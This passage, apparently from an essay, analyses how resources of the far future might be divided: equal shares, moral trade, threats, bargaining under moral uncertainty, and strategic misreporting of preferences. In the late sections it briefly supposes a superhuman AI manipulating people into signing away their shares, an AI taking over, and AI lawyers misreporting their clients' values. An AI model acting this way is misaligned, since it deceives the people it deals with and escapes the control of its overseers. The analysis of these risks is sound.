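| Both | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In the denosed columns, each man gets his maximum of 3 when only the libertine reads, so the first bargain selects that outcome. The second bargain starts from there and moves to the outcome in which only the prude reads, which raises each man's true utility from 1 to 2. The first bargain gives each man freedom in his own affairs, which they can trade away in the second if both gain.

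Kosoy gives a more appealing example. If Alice's and Bob's utopias each contain something that the other person finds revolting and the owner doesn't much care about, the second bargain removes both things.

Denosing protects an owner less when the owner's project affects beings who aren't parties. The pain of Ben's animals, or of people he creates, is not part of any party's experience, so it belongs to $y$, and Ana's objection to it still counts in the first bargain. That is good for the animals, but it also gives great leverage to anyone with an extreme view about $y$. A person who sincerely thinks an empty universe is better than one with any suffering would gain nothing from any ordinary deal. Kosoy suggested a stronger denosing for such outliers, which lets them imagine $y$ as ideal too. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a rule for picking outliers might also exclude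 the concerns of altruists who worry about extreme suffering, and nobody offered a principled way to decide who counts as an outlier.

The same participant raised a harder problem. Suppose Ben wants to experience, in every detail, what it is like for Ana to suffer. His experiences would then contain a suffering copy of Ana. If he controls everything he experiences, the copy suffers in the first bargain, and Ana starts the second bargain from that outcome and can't change it unless Ben agrees. If the copy instead counts as Ana and gets what she wants, Ben's utopia is ruined. For example, someone who wanted to experience Hitler's suffering would instead experience Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

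Kosoy answered that a rigorous treatment would need a version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she works on about how an agent can reason about a physical world that contains it. In that version, a party's denosed preferences would not extend to running other parties' minds. Almost any experience would count as satisfying Ben's wish to observe Ana's suffering, since the maximization could count anything as a simulation of her. The objector doubted that this would work if Ben's wish were indirect, such as a wish for strong evidence that Ana is really the one suffering. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic, but she acknowledged that the theory still has a serious unsolved problem of its own.

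Another drawback is that the first bargain uses death as its threat point, which favours people who don't mind dying. The designers of an AI could replace the first bargain with equal division, in which everyone uses their own share as they please, and hold only the second. This would keep the appeal of equal shares, but the second bargain would begin from a world in which Ben hunts.

### Moral trade

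Paying Ben to stop hunting is a form of moral trade, which Ord (2015) defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

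Moral trade can work even between opponents. Suppose Rebecca is about to give \$1,000 to a gun-rights campaign, and Christopher \$1,000 to a gun-control campaign. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give both sums to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two political donations as equivalent to \$500 for their own side, and should accept the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

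Trades like this don't take outsiders into account. If Ana pays Ben to replace the hunting with casinos, Cleo may think the world has got worse. Ord expects such losses to be smaller than the benefits to outsiders if people of all views take part. Some people would also object to the payment itself, because they think Ben has no right to hunt and Ana shouldn't have to pay him to stop. They object to the rule that owners may do as they like, so more trading won't resolve their objection.

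Moral trade gains the most when people want different things from the world. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a future in which a majority with ordinary tastes turns the Milky Way into its utopia, while a small group that wants as much happiness as possible takes every other reachable galaxy. Both get nearly everything they want. If two groups want the same resources and their utility is proportional to how much they hold, they gain much less from trade. Forethought considers two such parties with a galaxy each, one devoted to pleasure and one to freedom. Both could build societies that are nearly as blissful and as free as possible. Each party would then get almost full value from two galaxies instead of one, so trade can at most double what it has.

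More generally, suppose $n$ parties each own a galaxy, and some mixed project achieves a fraction $q$ of the best possible value on every party's view. If the best use of one galaxy is worth 1 to its owner, joining the project changes that to $nq$. Two parties gain only if $q$ is more than a half, and at 60% each gains a fifth. A hundredfold gain would require a project nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems at once, and Forethought doubts that one usually exists. Similar values can reduce the gains from trade. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods. Claudia, who cares about the environment, has more to offer either of them than they have to offer each other.

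The limit of two assumes that the other party's original project is worth nothing to you. If it has negative value to you, trade can more than double your utility. For example, Ana's utility rises from 4 to about 8.9 if she gives Ben the ninth of her galaxy that he requires. Moral trade is therefore most valuable when it stops something abhorrent, which also makes it profitable to threaten abhorrent things.

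### Threats made with a share

Ord saw that moral trade could reward bad behaviour, since someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might take it up in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He wasn't very worried, because people would stop offering to pay if they thought the offers made things worse overall.

The danger grows if people can commit themselves in advance. Suppose Ben doesn't even like hunting, and values a galaxy at 9 with it and 10 without it. He would normally not hunt, and he and Ana would have 10 each. But if he irrevocably commits to hunting unless she gives him part of her galaxy, she is better off giving him any amount less than 0.6 of it. If she gives him 0.6, he has 16 and she has 4, which is what she would have if he hunted. Equal shares stop Ben from gaining by threatening Ana's land, but he can still gain by threatening to misuse his own.

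In *Convergence and Compromise* (August 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a similar case, in which Alice threatens to mistreat animals to extort resources from Bob. Both sides of an ordinary trade can agree that it did no harm, but Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice in it, whether or not he gives in. In a summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds that groups could modify their own values to make such threats credible. The iron-clad contracts that he and Moorhouse expect to make trade easier would presumably make threats easier too.

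MacAskill and Moorhouse think threats could undo the gains from trade. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried a threat out. And if some threats are carried out, a small amount of harm could outweigh a great deal of good. Suppose a unit of resources spent on something terrible does $k$ times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. Then the future is worth nothing once a fraction $1/(1+k)$ of all resources goes to terrible things, even if the rest is spent well. For $k = 100$, that is about 1%. MacAskill and Moorhouse call for costly efforts to prevent threats if necessary, but also say that they haven't looked into threats deeply and that little has been written about them publicly.

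An AI that computes the trades itself could block many of these deals by working out what Ben would do with his galaxy if nobody could pay him, and using that as the starting point. Since he would plant gardens, Ana would owe him nothing, and his commitment would be pointless. For this to work, the AI has to ignore commitments and any change Ben made to his values in order to be paid. The same difficulty arises when people edit their values to avoid contributing to shared goals.

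Sincere cruelty is harder to deal with. The cruel 1% from the lottery example couldn't harm the other parties, but they could create people to torment. If ordinary people minded this as much as being tormented themselves, they would again be better off giving the 1% everything in return for a promise to hurt no one. Equal shares avoid the lottery's flaw only if people care less about created victims than about themselves. If they cared a tenth as much, then with the same figures as before, ordinary people would together be willing to give up as much as a tenth of all resources. The cruel 1% might settle for much less, but the AI would still be rewarding them for wanting to torture people.

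A simple ban on torture would take far fewer resources. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. They also worry that majorities would ban things that minorities value greatly, which MacAskill's summary compares to today's laws against psychedelic drugs. A ban only on making beings suffer without their consent would protect Ben's animals and still let Sen's libertine read his novel. It would also let an owner fill a galaxy with digital servants designed to enjoy their servitude. *Convergence and Compromise* lists this among the things that might be wrong even though nobody complains.

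## Equal shares for moral theories

Resources can be divided among value systems instead of people, since millions of people may share one value system. Philosophers have studied shares and trade in most detail for a single person who doesn't know which of several moral theories is right. In their models, each theory controls a share of that person's resources.

### An investment banker's donations

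In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), the philosopher Harry Lloyd describes an investment banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She thinks one moral theory is 60% likely to be true and another 40% likely. On the first theory, global health charities are by far the best use of the money, and climate charities, which benefit future generations, come next. The second theory reverses that order, and the two agree about everything else. Lloyd thinks she should give 60% to global health and 40% to climate charities.

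The usual approaches to moral uncertainty don't support that split. If she acts on the theory she finds most likely, she gives everything to global health. The most popular approach is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the action with the highest average support across theories, weighted by credence. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar for its favourite cause is worth five times as much as a dollar for the other. If $h$ per cent of the money goes to global health, the result scores $5h + (100-h)$ on the health theory and $h + 5(100-h)$ on the climate theory. The weighted average is $260 + 0.8h$, which is highest when she gives everything to global health. She would still give everything to global health if her credences were 51% and 49%.

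In his property rights theory, Lloyd instead imagines a market in which each moral theory has an owner who is certain that it is true. Each owner receives a fraction of the banker's resources equal to the banker's credence in her theory, so every percentage point of credence brings the same amount of money. She can spend her share however she likes, and can trade or sign contracts with the other owners. The banker should do whatever the owners' choices add up to. Here the owners have nothing to offer each other, because any dollar that moves from one cause to the other helps one owner and hurts the other. So 60% goes to global health and 40% to climate charities.

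Splitting money like this can look like a mistake that investors are known to make. They often spread their savings evenly over whatever funds their provider offers, so people offered four bond funds and one stock fund will often put four fifths of their money into bonds. Lloyd answers that his intuition about the charities survives reflection much better than intuitions about investments do. He also argues that averaging is harder to justify for moral uncertainty. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect their luck to even out, but a theory that is wrong about one decision will be wrong about every decision of the same kind.

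### Trade and contracts between theories

The owners often have something to trade. Kathleen, another of Lloyd's characters, is choosing both a career and a charity. According to one theory, the world most needs climate researchers like her, and according to the other, it most needs donations to global health. The owner of the health theory can sell some of her share of Kathleen's working hours to the climate owner for money. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than her credence in the climate theory alone would suggest, works the remaining hours as a software developer, and gives all her spare income to global health.

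The owners still have to agree on a price. Lloyd avoids the Nash bargaining solution because it needs utility functions that reflect attitudes to gambles in the standard way, and some moral theories don't have them. A theory may give extra weight to the worst possible outcome, for instance. His alternative, Position Maximin, uses only rankings:

1. List the efficient outcomes that no owner likes less than having no deal.
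2. For each owner, score an outcome by the fraction of the list that she likes no better than that outcome.
3. Choose the outcome whose lowest score is highest.

Suppose one owner ranks three outcomes X, Y, Z, another ranks them Z, Y, X, and a third ranks them Y, X, Z. Y scores at least two thirds with every owner, while X and Z each score only a third with at least one owner, so Position Maximin picks Y. When Ana and Ben traded near and far resources from equal shares, the possible deals gave Ben between 0 and 0.375 of the near resources. Position Maximin picks the midpoint, 0.1875, as does Nash's rule.

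A midpoint depends on the unit of measurement. Lloyd assumes that every resource has a privileged scale, such as hours rather than hours squared for time. This is reasonable for Kathleen's career but less obviously so for the future of the universe, where the midpoint between two masses doesn't correspond to the midpoint between the amounts of entropy that black holes of those masses can absorb.

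Contracts over time let an owner save her influence for the decisions that matter most to her. Suppose a person has 50% credence in each of two theories, whose owners are Ana and Ben. The person can spend 100 units of money now and another 100 later. Ana's favourite project, available only now, is worth 10 per unit to her and 1 to Ben. Ben's favourite, available only later, is worth 10 per unit to him and 1 to her. A third project, available both times, is worth 2 per unit to each of them. If they act separately, each spends half of their money on the third project, and each gets 750 units of value. If Ben lets Ana direct all the money now and she lets him direct all of it later, each gets 1,100.

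The owners can also insure each other. In another of Lloyd's examples, the later money has only a 20% chance of arriving. If it does, Ben's favourite later project would score -16 per unit for Ana. Without a contract, her expected score is 0 and Ben's is 100. They agree that Ben will direct all the money now, and that if more money arrives, about 75 of the 100 units will go to a project Ana likes, instead of 50. Ana's expected score rises to about 36 and Ben's to about 115.

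If the money does arrive, Lloyd thinks the person should drop this contract and do what the owners would have agreed on if she had always known the money was coming, which is to spend about 55 units on Ana's project. He doesn't want people governed by the "dead hand" of their past evidence. He treats changes of belief the same way, so if the person loses confidence in Ana's theory, Ana's claims under old contracts shrink.

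Revising a deal in this way makes sense for theories, since nobody suffers when a person stops believing one, but between people it would break a promise. Ana paid for her insurance up front, and if she gets only 55 units instead of 75, her expected score is about -33, worse than if she had never signed. An AI that revised deals between people whenever it learned something new would give them good reason to refuse insurance.

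### Lotteries for indivisible choices

Some choices have no intermediate option. For these, Lloyd gives each owner a chance of deciding equal to the person's credence in her theory, and lets the owners trade their chances or sign contracts before the draw. If there are many indivisible units of a resource, each unit gets its own draw. The more units there are, the closer the result comes to proportional division.

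Lloyd returned to these cases with Patrick Kaczmarek and Michael Plant. Their *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025) describes two flooding mine shafts, with 10 giraffes in one and 20 canaries in the other. You can block either shaft and save all the animals in it, or block neither and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. You are equally torn between a theory on which all the animals count the same and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

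| | All animals count the same | A canary counts a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |
| Coin flip between the two shafts | 15 | 7.5 |

Both owners prefer blocking neither shaft to the coin flip, so they sign a contract to do that whoever wins the draw. (The paper's own table gives this option 16 and 8, which doesn't fit the numbers of animals saved, but the owners would sign either way.)

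In other cases, the owners have nothing to agree on. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill two people unless you push a man in front of it, and you have 10% credence that you should push him. The lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery would most probably select, which here is not pushing.

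An AI that adopted the alternative for humanity would choose the option with the most support on every such question, unless the minority could trade for a concession. Under the lottery, a minority would sometimes win, and everyone else would have to accept the result.

### Where the proportional split comes from

Kaczmarek and colleagues call their version the Moral Marketplace Theory. It keeps the owners and their shares in proportion to credence, but replaces Position Maximin with the Nash bargaining solution. The threat point is the outcome in which each owner spends her own share as her theory recommends. In the banker's case, no deal makes both owners better off than that, so the 60–40 split comes from the threat point, not the bargaining. The mathematics gives someone who doesn't already believe in proportional shares no new reason to accept them.

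The bargaining has more to do when the owners' projects conflict. Suppose Jane is equally torn between the view that creating happy people makes the world better and the view that it harms them terribly. Let $f$, $c$ and $m$ be the fractions of her money that go to a fertility charity, a contraception charity and a malaria charity. The two theories' scores are

$$10f - 10c + 3m \quad \text{and} \quad -10f + 10c + 3m.$$

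If each owner funds her favourite, the effects cancel and both scores are 0. If both fund the malaria charity, both scores are 3, which maximizes the product of the gains. Funding it together is a moral trade between theories held by one person.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also use the Nash solution, but with two differences. They count each gain in proportion to the credence $p_i$ by maximizing

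$$\prod_i (u_i - d_i)^{p_i},$$

and they leave the threat point open. Lloyd's appendix states this asymmetric Nash solution so that readers can compare it with his own theory, which doesn't use it. He thinks the choice of the weighted version lacks a good justification.

The threat point matters for the banker. If both theories' scores rise linearly with spending, the split is again 60–40 whether the threat point is a lottery over who decides or the worst outcome for each side. But if the health theory is cautious about gambles, so that its score is the square root of the fraction spent on health, health gets only about half of the money with the lottery threat point and about 43% with the worst-outcome threat point. If the threat point is each owner's own share, health keeps 60% however cautious its theory is, because its owner can always refuse to deal.

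Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also worry about how many decisions to bundle together. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing extinction. She is equally torn between a utilitarian theory and common sense. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one and strongly favours preventing extinction. Common sense slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly favours not killing. If she treats the choices separately, the Nash solution is to flip a coin for each. If she treats them as one choice, she lets two die and gives the money to preventing extinction. Each theory rates that outcome at 9 on a scale from -10 to 10, compared with an average of 0 for the coin flips.

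Bundling every decision in a lifetime would remove the ambiguity, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider that impractical and think any smaller bundle would be arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should bundle whatever they are able to decide now. The largest bundle might be much less impractical for an AI planning a settlement for the whole future than for Jenny, which favours bargaining in the AI's case. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged their bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but by 2024 they thought it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

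### The moral parliament

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* applies several of these methods to charitable budgets. Users enter their credences in different worldviews and choose a voting or bargaining procedure. If the bargainers reach no agreement, each worldview spends its own share of the budget, as in the Moral Marketplace Theory. Rethink Priorities' guide to the tool, *Metanormative Methods*, reports that bargains happen somewhat rarely with this fallback.

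The main reason is that each worldview usually has a project that suits it very well. One favours animals, another people alive today, another future generations, and each sees little value in the others' projects. To be worth funding, a compromise project has to be roughly half as good as each worldview's favourite, or better. The same threshold appeared when two parties considered merging their galaxies. In the banker's case the threshold is 60%. If each owner moves a dollar to a third charity, each loses 5 from her own dollar and 1 from the other owner's. The two dollars must therefore be worth more than 6 to each owner at the third charity, which is more than 3 per dollar, compared with 5 for a dollar to her favourite.

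The tool probably understates the gains from trade. It can't represent contracts over time, such as bets and insurance, which Rethink Priorities suspects may be among the most common bargains because they don't require a project that both sides like. Dividing broad worldviews into families of similar ones should also make compromises more common.

When the modellers instead measured gains from a neutral zero, they found compromises, but many worldviews would have preferred their own share. In the banker's case, for example, if zero means no donations, the credence-weighted Nash formula gives global health 65% of the money, and the climate owner would prefer to keep her 40%.

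The default can also decide which option wins. Suppose one worldview cares about suffering everywhere, and another cares only about its own neighbourhood. They are choosing between options A and B:

| Gains measured from | Option A | Option B | Nash's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | 2 and 10 (product 20) | 4 and 6 (product 24) | B |
| The worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 (product 120,024) | 10,004 and 8 (product 80,032) | A |

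Neither worldview's preferences have changed. When gains are measured from the worst outcome, the worldview that cares about everyone gains so much from either option that its preference for B hardly counts, and the local worldview gets its way. A party that dreads catastrophe loses influence when catastrophe is the default, much as Ana lost all the land to Ben because she valued survival, while a party that is content with the default can hold out for more. Giving each party its own share removes this sensitivity to catastrophe, but it makes compromises rarer.

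### Counting value systems

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues that giving everyone a say over advanced AI would give everyone's moral theories a seat in a real-life moral parliament, which hedges against a wrong theory controlling everything. Dividing resources equally among people would provide that kind of hedge.

But the proportion of people who hold a view isn't a credence. The banker's 60% is her estimate of how likely a theory is to be true, while 60% of humanity might hold a view because their parents did. Using idealized values narrows this gap only if reflection leads people towards the truth. Fairness may also require giving each person a share, but theories can't be treated unfairly. Lloyd's analogy starts with property among people and extends it to theories, so it can't be used to show that people deserve equal shares.

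The two kinds of share can be combined by giving each person an equal share, which they divide among theories according to their own credences after reflection. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive one galaxy. If Ana ends up with 60% credence in a theory that favours health and 40% in one that favours the climate, and Ben with 20% and 80%, then 0.8 of a galaxy goes to health and 1.2 to the climate. Rethink Priorities leaves a similar choice to its users, who can set the number of delegates to match a population or give some stakeholders more weight.

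Giving each value system an equal share, however few people hold it, would work badly. Suppose six people share one religion and four share another. Each religion gets half. If the four then split into two denominations over a point of doctrine, they get two thirds between them. Any rule that counts value systems one by one needs a test for when two similar views are really one, and nobody has a principled test. Acting on the most likely theory has the same weakness. In Rethink Priorities' example, someone has 40% credence in a theory that forbids clearing a forest where endangered monkeys live, and 30% in each of two theories that recommend clearing it to feed a village. If she acts on the most likely theory, she saves the forest, although she has 60% credence that she should clear it.

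If shares are proportional to people or credences, a view gains much less by splitting in two, because the halves together own what the whole view owned. It can still gain something in the bargaining. Suppose Ben's view in the near and far example splits into two identical views, each with half of his share, and both care about the total outcome regardless of who owns what. The ordinary Nash solution from equal shares now counts Ben's gain twice, and his side's amount of near resources rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

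Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's exponents prevent this, since $x^{\alpha} x^{\beta} = x^{\alpha + \beta}$. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the version without exponents and say that the difference is unimportant for their purposes, but it would matter in a settlement among billions of people. Exact copies don't affect Position Maximin, because adding one doesn't change the lowest score, but the rule gives a theory with 1% credence as much influence over the gains from a deal as one with 99%. A market with common prices has neither problem when people's wants scale with their budgets, because two half-budgets buy what one whole budget buys.

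### Theories that claim more is at stake

Suppose you move your credence from one theory to another that ranks every action the same way but says that everything matters a hundred times more. If you maximize expected choiceworthiness, you should follow the new theory's advice much more often than you followed the old one's. Under Lloyd's theory, nothing changes. Critics can fairly ask whether a good rule would ignore this difference.

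Lloyd responds that the difference doesn't exist, because different theories share no common scale. His best example compares total utilitarianism, which says to maximize the sum of happiness, with average utilitarianism, which says to maximize happiness per person. Raising the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness would be a gain on the total view and a loss on the average view. If a unit of total happiness matters as much on one theory as a unit of average happiness does on the other, the gain is 12 billion times as large as the loss. A different conversion rate avoids this but gives an equally absurd result in another case, such as adding a billion people while lowering average happiness by 0.1%.

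That comparison does look hopeless, but others look easier. Two utilitarian theories might agree about everything that involves only humans, while one of them also counts animals. Saving a human life then seems to matter equally on both. Lloyd objects that the theories don't fully agree about humans, because only one of them ever permits harming a human to help animals. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against all comparisons. If even a few are possible, equal shares leave out something relevant.

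With equal shares, the outcome can still reflect how much a decision matters within each theory, provided there is something to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism, who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. If that were the only decision, Lloyd's lottery would give a 60% chance of eating meat. If there are other decisions, the owner of the permissive theory has little reason to insist on meat, and the owner of the strict one can get her agreement by offering little in return. In a division of galaxies, parties nearly always have something else to trade.

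Ignoring claims about stakes across theories also protects against fanaticism, where a very improbable theory dominates decisions because enough would be at stake if it were true. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a tiny credence that cutting down a tree is as wrong as killing many people. If you maximize expected choiceworthiness, that credence could determine what you do with every forest. With shares, a theory with a one-in-a-million credence gets a millionth of the resources, which would still be 20,000 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach.

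The protection doesn't extend to uncertainty about facts, because each owner in Lloyd's model uses the person's estimates of what is likely to happen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention that there are about $10^{19}$ insects alive at any time. An owner whose theory counts all suffering equally might spend her whole share on insects because of a tiny chance that they can feel, but she couldn't spend the other owners' shares.

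## Computed trade and actual trade

The owners in Lloyd's market are imaginary, so their consent to contracts is not an issue. Real people can object to deals that someone else makes for them. This is a problem for computed trade, in which the AI works out the exchanges and brings about the result. It is much less of a problem for actual trade, in which people hold real shares and decide for themselves.

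### A contract that nobody signed

Suppose the AI computes the CEEI for Ana and Ben and divides the resources accordingly. Ana gets all the near resources and Ben gets all the far ones, without either being asked. If they object, the AI can answer that they would have agreed to this trade.

Dworkin rejected this kind of answer in a 1973 criticism of Rawls, who had defended his principles of justice as ones that people would accept if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract and binds nobody. If you would have sold a painting for \$100 on Monday, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable, it would be absurd for a court to make you sell it for \$100 on Wednesday.

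The seller knew less on Monday than on Wednesday, whereas the idealized Ana knows more than the real one. The idealized Ana's choices are therefore good evidence of what would be good for the real Ana, but they aren't promises the real Ana made. A defender of computed trade has to argue that the result is fair, rather than that people consented to it. Part of that argument is that CEEI leaves nobody envious or worse off than with an equal share, but only as judged by their idealized values. For example, if reflection would lead Ana to value worship over gardens, the AI would replace gardens she loves with temples to a god she doesn't yet believe in.

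The AI could let people refuse the computed result and take an equal share of everything instead. In a large market, one refusal hardly changes what anyone else gets. But when many people fund a goal together, a right to refuse lets each of them free ride on the others' contributions.

Computed trade also needs information that may not exist. In *Liberalism Forever*, a 2026 defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib accept that computers can combine information better than human planners. But much of the information an economy depends on is in people's heads in a form they can't put into words, and they reveal it only when they face real prices and choose. On a stronger view, which Goldstein and Salib take from the economist Friedrich Hayek, the choice creates the information, so the AI can't read it beforehand.

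The stronger view seems doubtful if an AI can predict people's choices reliably. But while an AI could test its predictions of ordinary choices against what people then do, it could not test its predictions of idealized choices this way, because nobody has ever observed a person choosing with ideal knowledge. Computed trade also requires a nearly complete account of everyone's mind, whereas a market requires buyers to reveal only what they buy.

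### Trading with abler traders

Forethought's discussion of early agreements describes one form of actual trade, in which the United States would give every citizen an equal claim to the stars it controls, as "star credits" that people could sell. Ana could then keep her gardens until she changed her mind.

She would also face traders far more capable than she is. A superhuman AI, acting for a rival or for itself, could probably find a legal way to get her to sign everything away. Courts release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but usually not from contracts that were just foolish.

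Persuasion causes a subtler problem. Economists often separate fairness from efficiency by appeal to the second welfare theorem: under certain conditions, a market can reach any efficient division if someone first redistributes the starting holdings. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks what this requires when some traders are AI systems whose abilities far exceed what institutions can check. The usual proof then needs seven conditions:

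1. Prices that support the chosen division exist.
2. The list of who counts stays fixed.
3. The law directly protects any right that no amount of goods could replace.
4. If an AI system's preferences vary with context, a stable rule settles which of them count.
5. Nobody manipulates anyone's preferences between the redistribution and the trading.
6. Trading doesn't depend on agents rewriting, copying or merging themselves, or else prices or rules cover it.
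7. Institutions can tell the intended outcome from one that only looks like it.

Perrier argues that the usual proof requires each of the seven conditions. This leaves open whether all seven are enough and whether another proof could work with fewer.

The fifth condition is the one most specific to actual trade. Suppose Ben receives his galaxy, and before the market opens a trader convinces him that he will never want more than a comfortable house on Earth. He sells the galaxy for the house. The starting shares were right for Ben as he was when he received them, but he traded on values the trader had persuaded him to adopt. Perrier allows changes of mind that come from a person's own learning or from public information, so the condition depends on telling persuasion from teaching. Computed trade removes the gap between receiving shares and trading them, because the AI hands out the shares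 and works out the exchanges at once. Persuaders would then have to change people's values before the AI reads them, and those changes would also have to survive reflection.

Forethought suggests several safeguards for early deals. People could have to show that they understand a deal before signing it. A later AI model could cancel deals that were badly judged when people made them. The law could also limit the share of their future claim that people may commit, for example to 10%. Such a limit caps both the losses from foolish trades and the gains from good ones. In the example of the twenty star systems, free exchange raised each party from 20 to 30. If each party may trade only one system in ten, each reaches 22.

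Actual trade also needs someone to enforce ownership. A title to a galaxy is only a record, and owning wealth didn't stop the Spanish from taking it from the Aztecs. If an AI becomes the strongest power, people's titles will depend on its goals as much as computed trade does. One reply is that a well-behaved AI would follow the rules of its developers and governments, who have an interest in keeping property and money. But today's systems don't reliably follow their written rules. And an AI that cared about everyone's interests would have little reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over, which counts in favour of starting again from equal shares.

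Distance makes actual trade harder still. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which is 110 million light-years across. Delegates sent as radio signals from its edge would take 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and the decisions would take as long to return. A trillion years would allow about 10,000 rounds. Tomasik concludes that the easiest time to divide the future is before the first probes leave. Each side could get its own region, or every probe could carry the same compromise, so that nobody gains by settling more than their share. That favours computed trade for distant galaxies, if minds that go on learning for billions of years can keep to the compromise.

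### Lying about what you want

If the AI has to rely on what people tell it, they can gain by misleading it. In 1972 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proved that, with a finite number of traders, no rule can always be efficient, leave everyone at least as well off as with their starting share, and make honesty each person's best policy whatever the others say. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018) recount the result in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*.

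Ana values near resources four times as much as far ones, while Ben values them equally. If they start with equal shares, the efficient deals that both would accept give Ben all the far resources and a fraction $b$ of the near ones, where $b$ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.375.

- If Ben claims that near is worth 3.9 times as much to him as far, his equal share is worth 2.45 by that claim. To leave him no worse off, the AI must make $b$ at least 0.37.
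- If Ana claims that near is worth only 1.1 times as much to her as far, the AI can't make $b$ more than 0.05 without leaving her, by her claim, below her equal share.

No value of $b$ is both above 0.37 and below 0.05, so whatever the AI would choose for honest reports, at least one of them can gain by lying.

The temptation to lie about one's values weakens in large markets, and not only in Peysakhovich and Kroer's model with randomly drawn values. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved that the most any one person can gain by manipulating prices shrinks toward zero as the economy grows by adding copies of the same people. The same holds when a growing economy approaches one whose equilibrium prices don't jump in response to small changes. If prices can jump, a single lie might still matter. This is a worry when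 dividing burdens, where a tiny change in reported values can abruptly change the outcome.

Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that even when each person usually gains little by misreporting, everyone's misreports together can produce an outcome far from the competitive one.

A lie told by a group can be hard to sustain. Suppose there are a hundred people like Ana and a hundred like Ben, and all the Bens agree to claim that near is worth 3.9 times as much as far. The price of near rises to 3.9 times that of far, and each Ben ends up with about 1.37 units instead of 1. But a Ben who reported honestly could sell his half unit of near at the inflated price and have 2.45 units of far, so the lie works only if the group can discipline its members. When people report their demands and the AI finds the prices, an honest person also always does at least as well as with her starting share, whatever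 the others claim.

People who lie about their preferences can still end up with an equal-income market division. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two people who divide several goods by a bargaining rule such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Each may report any increasing, concave utility function, along with a way to break ties. Sobel proved that any constrained equal-income competitive division for their true utilities is an equilibrium outcome of this game, meaning that neither could do better by changing only their own report.

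"Constrained" means that people choose the best bundle within their budget among those that exist, so Ben can't ask for two units of far when there is only one. Suppose that he and Ana both report that near is worth $r$ times as much as far, with $r$ between 1 and 4, and that each gets nothing without a deal. Both bargaining rules give each person at least half of what they claim everything would be worth to them. So whatever one person reports, they can get at most half of the total value, measured at the other's reported rate. The best Ana can do is to take $(r+1)/(2r)$ of near, and the best Ben can do is to take all of far and the rest of near.

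With $r = 1$ this is the CEEI, worth 4 to Ana and 1 to Ben. With $r = 4$ they get 2.5 and 1.375. Every deal that both would accept from equal shares is therefore an equilibrium. Sobel's theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria either, so it shows that liars can reach the equal-income outcome, but not that they will. In *Coalitional Fairness and Distortion of Utilities*, Lahiri (1989) proved a similar result for any finite number of people, under rules that choose coalitionally fair divisions (roughly, ones where no group would prefer the combined share of another group of the same size).

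Kosoy suggested giving each person an AI lawyer, which would report to the bargaining system whatever served its client best. Clients would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and skilled negotiators would have no advantage over anyone else. She admitted that the result would not be the ideal bargain, because the lawyers would still misreport.

Wei Dai thought the damage could be much worse. Kosoy's bargain took everyone's death as the threat point, and a lawyer could gain by claiming that acceptable outcomes were worse than death for its client, to remove them from the negotiation. Only the risk that all the lawyers would do this and leave no possible agreement would restrain them. Dai concluded that the chance of everyone dying couldn't be zero. He also thought that lawyers would bluff more if the real consequence of failure were milder.

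Suppose two lawyers divide one unit between their clients. If both are honest, each client gets 0.5. If only one bluffs, that lawyer's client gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. If both bluff, the talks fail. When failure leaves the clients with nothing, each lawyer bluffs 40% of the time in equilibrium and the talks fail 16% of the time. When failure leaves each client with 0.2, each lawyer bluffs two thirds of the time and the talks fail 44% of the time. Letting clients fall back on their equal shares would therefore make failure survivable and probably common. Common prices would help, because they leave the lawyers less to haggle over.

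Kosoy agreed that the lawyers weren't a satisfactory solution. She listed others, including uploading people's minds so that the AI could inspect them, teaching it from evidence that predates any reason to lie, and using perfect lie detectors. She wasn't sure whether a lie detector could catch self-deception.

### Why the strong would accept equal shares

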